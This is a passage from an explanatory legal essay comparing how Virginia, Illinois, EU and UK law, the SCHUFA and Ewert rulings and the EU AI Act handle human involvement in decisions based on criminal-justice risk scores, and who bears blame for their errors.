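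Federal prisons already use predictions in a similar way. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* describes a Bureau of Prisons system that predicts misconduct by newly admitted prisoners and assigns their security levels accordingly. The Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory also includes PATTERN, which predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend. The department classes PATTERN as "high-impact", meaning that it could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that such a tool could in effect decide who gets access to programmes and services. In Louisiana, where parole requires completed courses as well as a low score, a prisoner who loses access to a course could also lose the chance of release.

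## What the law requires of the human decision-maker and the tool's maker

Louisiana's legislature made a risk rating binding on its parole board. Lawmakers in Virginia and Illinois instead required a person to make the decision. Under European law, it also matters whether that person had any real part in the decision. The people who build a tool or bring it into use also have some duties.

### Virginia and Illinois

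Virginia's 2025 law requires whoever is charged with a decision, from pretrial detention to parole and rehabilitation, to make it, and a human decision-maker must always be involved. The law, now in the Code of Virginia (2025), covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. That seems broad enough to include a points formula like the PSA's when a computer calculates the score. The law's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said he wanted to prevent over-reliance on AI tools, which he thought were often biased and opaque, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

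The bill first put to the Virginia General Assembly would have required more of that person. It defined "human oversight" as a process in which a qualified person reviews and approves a tool's output. According to Plural Policy's summary, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), a tool's recommendation could not be the "sole basis" for a decision. The enacted text contains neither phrase, so a judge who looks only at the score and signs the order seems to comply. A defendant could argue that such a judge has not really "made" the decision, as Oswald argues about English officers who follow an algorithm without thinking, but the Virginia statute provides no test for whether a judge has done so.

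Defendants in Virginia may also challenge a tool's recommendation in any way "permitted by law". This preserves the objections they already had but does not add a right to see the formula, so someone in Loomis's position would still not learn how the company had weighed his record.

Illinois has a rule of the "sole basis" kind. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Denial of pretrial release*, decisions before trial must be individualised, no single factor may be the only ground for detention, and a risk tool may not be the sole basis for denying release. By itself this is a weak limit, because a judge who wants to rely on a score can usually find one other fact to mention. Defendants get more protection from what prosecutors have to prove before a court can detain anyone. They must show by clear and convincing evidence that:

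- the defendant probably committed one of the offences on a list (the statutory phrase is "the proof is evident or the presumption great");
- the defendant poses a real and present threat to someone's safety, based on "specific articulable facts of the case", or is likely to flee deliberately;
- no release conditions could deal with the threat or the flight.

A group rate, such as a 40% rearrest rate among people with similar records, does not fit easily into this scheme because it is not a specific fact of the case. A threat that the defendant made to a witness is such a fact, and the score could add weight to it but could hardly replace it.

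The score of the woman in the 40% band counts every missed hearing, including those people forget, but the flight ground in the Illinois statute concerns "willful flight to avoid prosecution". Suppose that 80 of the 200 people in her band would miss court, but only eight of them would be running away. The rate relevant to the Illinois judge is then 4%. If her charge is an ordinary misdemeanour theft, the court cannot hold her under this section whatever her score, because the section does not list that offence.

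The procedure is also fuller than the five-minute video hearings in the mid-Atlantic city, which gives a judge a real chance to learn what a score leaves out. The hearing is usually in person, and the defendant has a lawyer and can testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the state's witnesses. A judge who orders detention must explain in writing why less restrictive conditions would not work, and must find at each later court appearance that detention is still necessary. The defendant can appeal a detention order.

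Illinois bars judges from denying release on a risk score alone, but its statute does not bar them from granting release because of a low score. Louisiana's rule works the opposite way, since a bad rating rules out parole but a good one does not guarantee it.

A defendant in Illinois can challenge the tool as well as the judge's use of it. According to *Key Accomplishments of the Pretrial Fairness Act* (2023), a summary by campaigners for the state's bail reform, defendants and their lawyers must receive information about the scoring system and can challenge the tool's validity in court. Another section of Illinois law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Statewide risk-assessment tool*, asks the state's supreme court to consider creating a tool that does not discriminate by race, gender, education, social and economic status or neighbourhood. The section defines a risk-assessment tool as an "empirically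 validated" instrument that demonstrates fewer missed hearings or prevents crime. Taken literally, this definition is very demanding. Designers can validate predictions with old court records, but to show that a tool reduces missed hearings, they would have to show that judges make better decisions with it. The Dane County trial did not find such an improvement.

### Meaningful human involvement

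The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive sets rules for how authorities such as the police use personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country can make exceptions by law, but only with safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention. The article also bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of specially protected data.

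A European parliament could therefore authorise an automatic rule about parole, but it would have to give prisoners access to someone who could intervene. Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind Louisiana prisoner whose hearing officials cancelled, had no such person to ask. The right would be useless to him unless the person who answered could restore the hearing.

Much depends on the word "solely". If an officer clicks "approve" on every result, one could say that either the officer or the software made each decision. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated* (2024), which is about migration and asylum, argues that the EU's legal definitions fail to capture systems that assist officials without replacing them. The argument applies equally to risk scores, because nearly all of the tools discussed so far assist officials in this way.

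Under Britain's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An officer's signature alone is thus not meaningful involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The new sections came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

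The same amendments made it easier for police to make decisions without human involvement. The old rule, in *Law enforcement processing* (2018), barred solely automated decisions with significant effects unless another law required or authorised them. A similar bar now applies only to "sensitive processing", which covers information such as ethnicity and health. For other data, a police force may let software make a significant decision if the force tells the person about the decision and enables them to make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

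None of the PSA's nine factors is sensitive in this sense. Under data protection law, a British force could probably use a similar formula to decide who may join a scheme like Durham's Checkpoint without involving an officer beforehand. The older rules Oswald describes, on fettering discretion and on when detention is necessary, would still apply.

When a human becomes involved only after a decision, instead of before it, the person affected has to know about the decision and object to it. People who are frightened, ill or without a lawyer are the least likely to do so. The reviewer also starts with the software's answer already on the screen. In that situation, Green and Chen's volunteers gave a score more weight than their own judgement.

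The police may withhold these safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing the prevention or investigation of crime, as long as they reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable" with meaningful human involvement. The amendments set no fixed deadline. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to require a proper review or to declare that a quick glance is enough.

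The four laws produce quite different results for an officer or judge who signs whatever the tool recommends without looking at the file.

| Law | Is this allowed? |
|---|---|
| Virginia | Apparently, because a person with authority made the decision |
| Illinois | Not to detain someone before trial |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Probably only if national law authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards |
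| UK rules for law enforcement | Yes for non-sensitive data, with safeguards; otherwise only with explicit consent or legal authority |

### What counts as meaningful in practice

British police have little current guidance on the new test. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has a page for law enforcement called *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*. The page still describes the old rule and carries a notice that it is under review, but its account of human intervention is still useful. The reviewer must analyse the decision carefully, consider all the available input and output data "rather than just a token review", and have the authority and competence to change the result.

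A custody sergeant who sees only the words "high risk" could not meet this standard, because the label does not show the data behind it. A sergeant who needs a supervisor's permission to depart from the score could not meet it either, unless the supervisor does the reviewing. HART is a harder case, because a sergeant could see all the facts about a person but could not follow how the tool's hundreds of decision trees had turned them into a result.

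In March 2026 the ICO published newer draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, and consultation on it closed on 29 May. It covers the general data protection rules that apply to employers, shops and most other organisations, and refers police to the older guide. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, under the draft a reviewer should have real authority, understand the output and be able to override it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that designing or building a system does not in itself count as meaningful involvement. If the ICO takes the same approach to policing, it will no longer be possible to defend fixing the answer in advance by arguing that a formula already contains the human judgement of the people who chose its weights.

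The regulator's work on recruitment suggests that organisations often get this wrong. Many employers told the regulator that their software only supported human decisions, but Inside Privacy reports that it often found no meaningful human involvement. The regulator's impact assessment for the draft also mentions "inconsistent implementation". A recruiter with 500 applications and a custody officer with a queue of suspects have similar reasons to accept the software's output.

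A statutory code of practice should eventually fill the gap. Regulations that require the Information Commissioner to write one came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and that its definition of automated decision-making refers to both the law enforcement rules and the general ones. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

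### When the score is itself the decision

The laws above treat the score as a step before the decision, but the EU's highest court held in a case about credit that calculating a score can itself be the decision.

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. Like a risk-assessment tool, it groups each person with others who share certain characteristics and assumes that they will behave similarly. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

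A court in Wiesbaden asked whether producing the score fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) finds a version of this rule in the EU's 1995 data protection directive. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union examined the rule's three conditions.

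- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The judges read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
- **Solely automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly before anyone at the bank did anything.

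The judges also considered that OQ could not get an explanation of the score's logic from either company if the score were treated as preparation and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation, because it would not have taken an automated decision. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

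As a result, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the company responsible, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person. Such a law must require sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and a way for the person to reach a human and challenge the result.

The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding that banks almost always refused people with low scores. The judges took this finding from the Wiesbaden court and did not ask how many of those people the banks would have refused without a score. This may not matter much in lending, but in the Dane County bail trial the judge's decisions usually matched the tool's recommendation even when the judge had not seen it, so a high agreement rate there would not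 show that the score was itself the decision.

### What carries over to criminal justice

The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs police and courts when they use personal data to deal with crime. The Court of Justice did not interpret the directive in OQ's case. But Article 11 of the directive has the same three elements as the GDPR rule: a decision, solely automated processing and a significant effect. A defendant in an EU country could therefore reasonably argue that "decision" means the same in both laws.

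The argument would work for only some tools. The PSA did not play a "determining role" in Dane County, where the judge departed from the recommendation in 24% of cases. TIGER would clearly meet the test if European law applied in Louisiana, because a moderate rating always rules out parole. HART might have met it too, since people it rated high or low risk could not join Checkpoint.

Part of the Court's reasoning is weaker under the Directive. The judges worried that OQ would be unable to use her GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the Directive's right of access does not include that information. A defendant who persuaded a court that the score was the decision could demand human intervention, but might still not learn how the tool had weighed his record.

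The ruling also applies to fewer designers than it first seems. SCHUFA built the scoring system, held OQ's data and calculated her score, so one company had all the duties. In criminal justice, different organizations often do these jobs. Arnold Ventures developed the PSA and publishes the formula, while staff in each county enter the facts and produce the scores. If an EU country used the same arrangement, the local agency would have the legal duties, and the people who decided that a pending charge is worth three points would probably have none, because they never handle defendants' data.

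The Court of Justice had dealt more directly with crime in 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case about airline passengers. Under EU law, police units check passenger data against databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court required staff to review each automated match individually before passing it on for action. Figures available to the Court supported this requirement, showing that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six people the systems had identified.

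The judges set more detailed requirements than either American statute does. The units must give staff clear and objective criteria for the review, keep records so that others can check it, and follow the reviewer's conclusion over the automated result when the two conflict. The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system produced a match.

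This kind of review suits a match better than a risk score. A reviewer can often find out that the system confused two people with the same name, which settles the matter, but cannot check whether the woman in the 40% band will come to court next month. The reviewer can correct her record and learn about the hospital stay, but if the record is right and there is no new information, there is no error to find. Courts that require human review of risk scores should therefore not expect it to remove mistakes at nearly the rate it does for passenger matches.

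### Duties on the makers and the agencies

The EU's AI Act places some duties directly on the people who make and sell these systems. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned the sale and use of AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

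This rule comes close to Antony Duff's view that the state must presume people harmless until their own conduct shows otherwise. It would stop police from singling out a man as a likely burglar because of his address and his debts. It probably affects bail and parole tools much less, because everyone they assess has already been charged with a crime or convicted of one, and the Act elsewhere lists some tools for predicting reoffending as "high-risk", meaning they are legal but regulated. The line between banned and regulated tools is not obvious. Any score is a kind of profiling, and adding one conviction to a list of social facts should not be enough to make a tool lawful.

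Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the official overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. Agencies that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. So if a screen shows "high risk" and hides the percentage, the maker may be at fault as well as the officer who relied on the label. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

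Article 14 also has the weakness that Green identifies in other oversight policies. A maker can provide a warning and an override button without showing that officials use them well. The Act also covers only "AI systems", a term that may not include a simple points table such as the PSA. A court could therefore avoid the Act's requirements by using an older, simpler tool, even though the PSA and a random forest raise the same question about who should decide.

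In Canada, a prisoner established the more basic duty of finding out whether a tool works for the people it is used on. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The federal prison service had assessed him with five tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which researchers had developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. The law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it had not done the research to find out.

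In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty by continuing to use the tools despite having good reason to doubt them. The majority did not find that the tools were actually biased. Two judges disagreed because they read the law as covering the accuracy of records, not the quality of predictions.

An agency has to check a tool's accuracy for each group separately. Suppose a tool predicts that 20% of the 1,000 prisoners in a risk band will reoffend. Of the 900 non-Indigenous prisoners, 180 (20%) do, and of the 100 Indigenous prisoners, 10 (10%) do. The overall rate is 19%, so anyone who checked only that figure would think the tool was working well. But the tool's estimate for Indigenous prisoners was twice their actual rate, and no prisoner or parole officer could discover this from a single file.

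*Ewert* makes the correctional service, which holds the data, responsible for checking that its tools are accurate for Indigenous prisoners. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin justices had a similar worry about minority defendants, but they required a written warning and left each judge to decide how to account for the problem. The Canadian remedy was also limited. The Court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and declared that the service had broken the law, but the declaration did not change his score or release him.

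### Who answers for the harm

When the law requires a human decision-maker, that person may be blamed for decisions they hardly controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

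Her main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control room had given them misleading information. Pilots can be in a similar position when an autopilot that normally flies the plane suddenly returns control to them in an emergency. They are formally in charge but have had little practice and have only moments to understand what is wrong.

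A custody officer who follows a mistaken score resembles these operators in some respects. The officer did not choose the outcome the tool predicts, its data, its weights or its cut-off, and may have had only minutes to find a fault that the designers missed over years. Elish's account fits judges less well. They have more power to refuse a score, and in the United States they generally cannot be sued for damages over their rulings, though a judge may lose an election after releasing someone who then commits a crime.

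Suing the designer is also difficult, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Suppose a man in the invented group's 10% band is released and attacks someone, and the victim claims that the tool was defective. One attack does not show that the band's rate was wrong, so the victim would need records of many other cases. The law on defective products also developed around physical goods such as cars and medicines, and does not easily apply to a published formula. Even if the victim overcame these problems, the designer would reply that a judge read the score, heard the evidence and ordered the release.

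Someone a court jailed needlessly is in a worse position than the victim of an attack, who can at least point to the attack, because he cannot show that he would have come to court.

The judge's final say thus protects the designer. Albright's work in Kentucky suggests that the score also gives the judge some protection from blame. The authority that adopts the tool may be the safest of the three. If a county sets a cut-off too low, many people will be jailed needlessly, but a judge will have issued a separate order for each of them. An appeal court will examine that order and will seldom ask whether the county had good grounds for the cut-off.

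Legislatures are even further from individual cases. Voters can remove Louisiana's lawmakers, and Alexander could challenge the law, but nobody was obliged to explain to him why his rating should keep him in prison.

The rules on human involvement do not close this gap, because they specify what an official must do with a score but mostly do not cover how it is produced. *Ewert* and the AI Act partly cover that earlier stage by requiring agencies to check their tools and manufacturers to build tools that officials can question. None of these laws requires anyone to justify a cut-off to a person whose score falls just above it.
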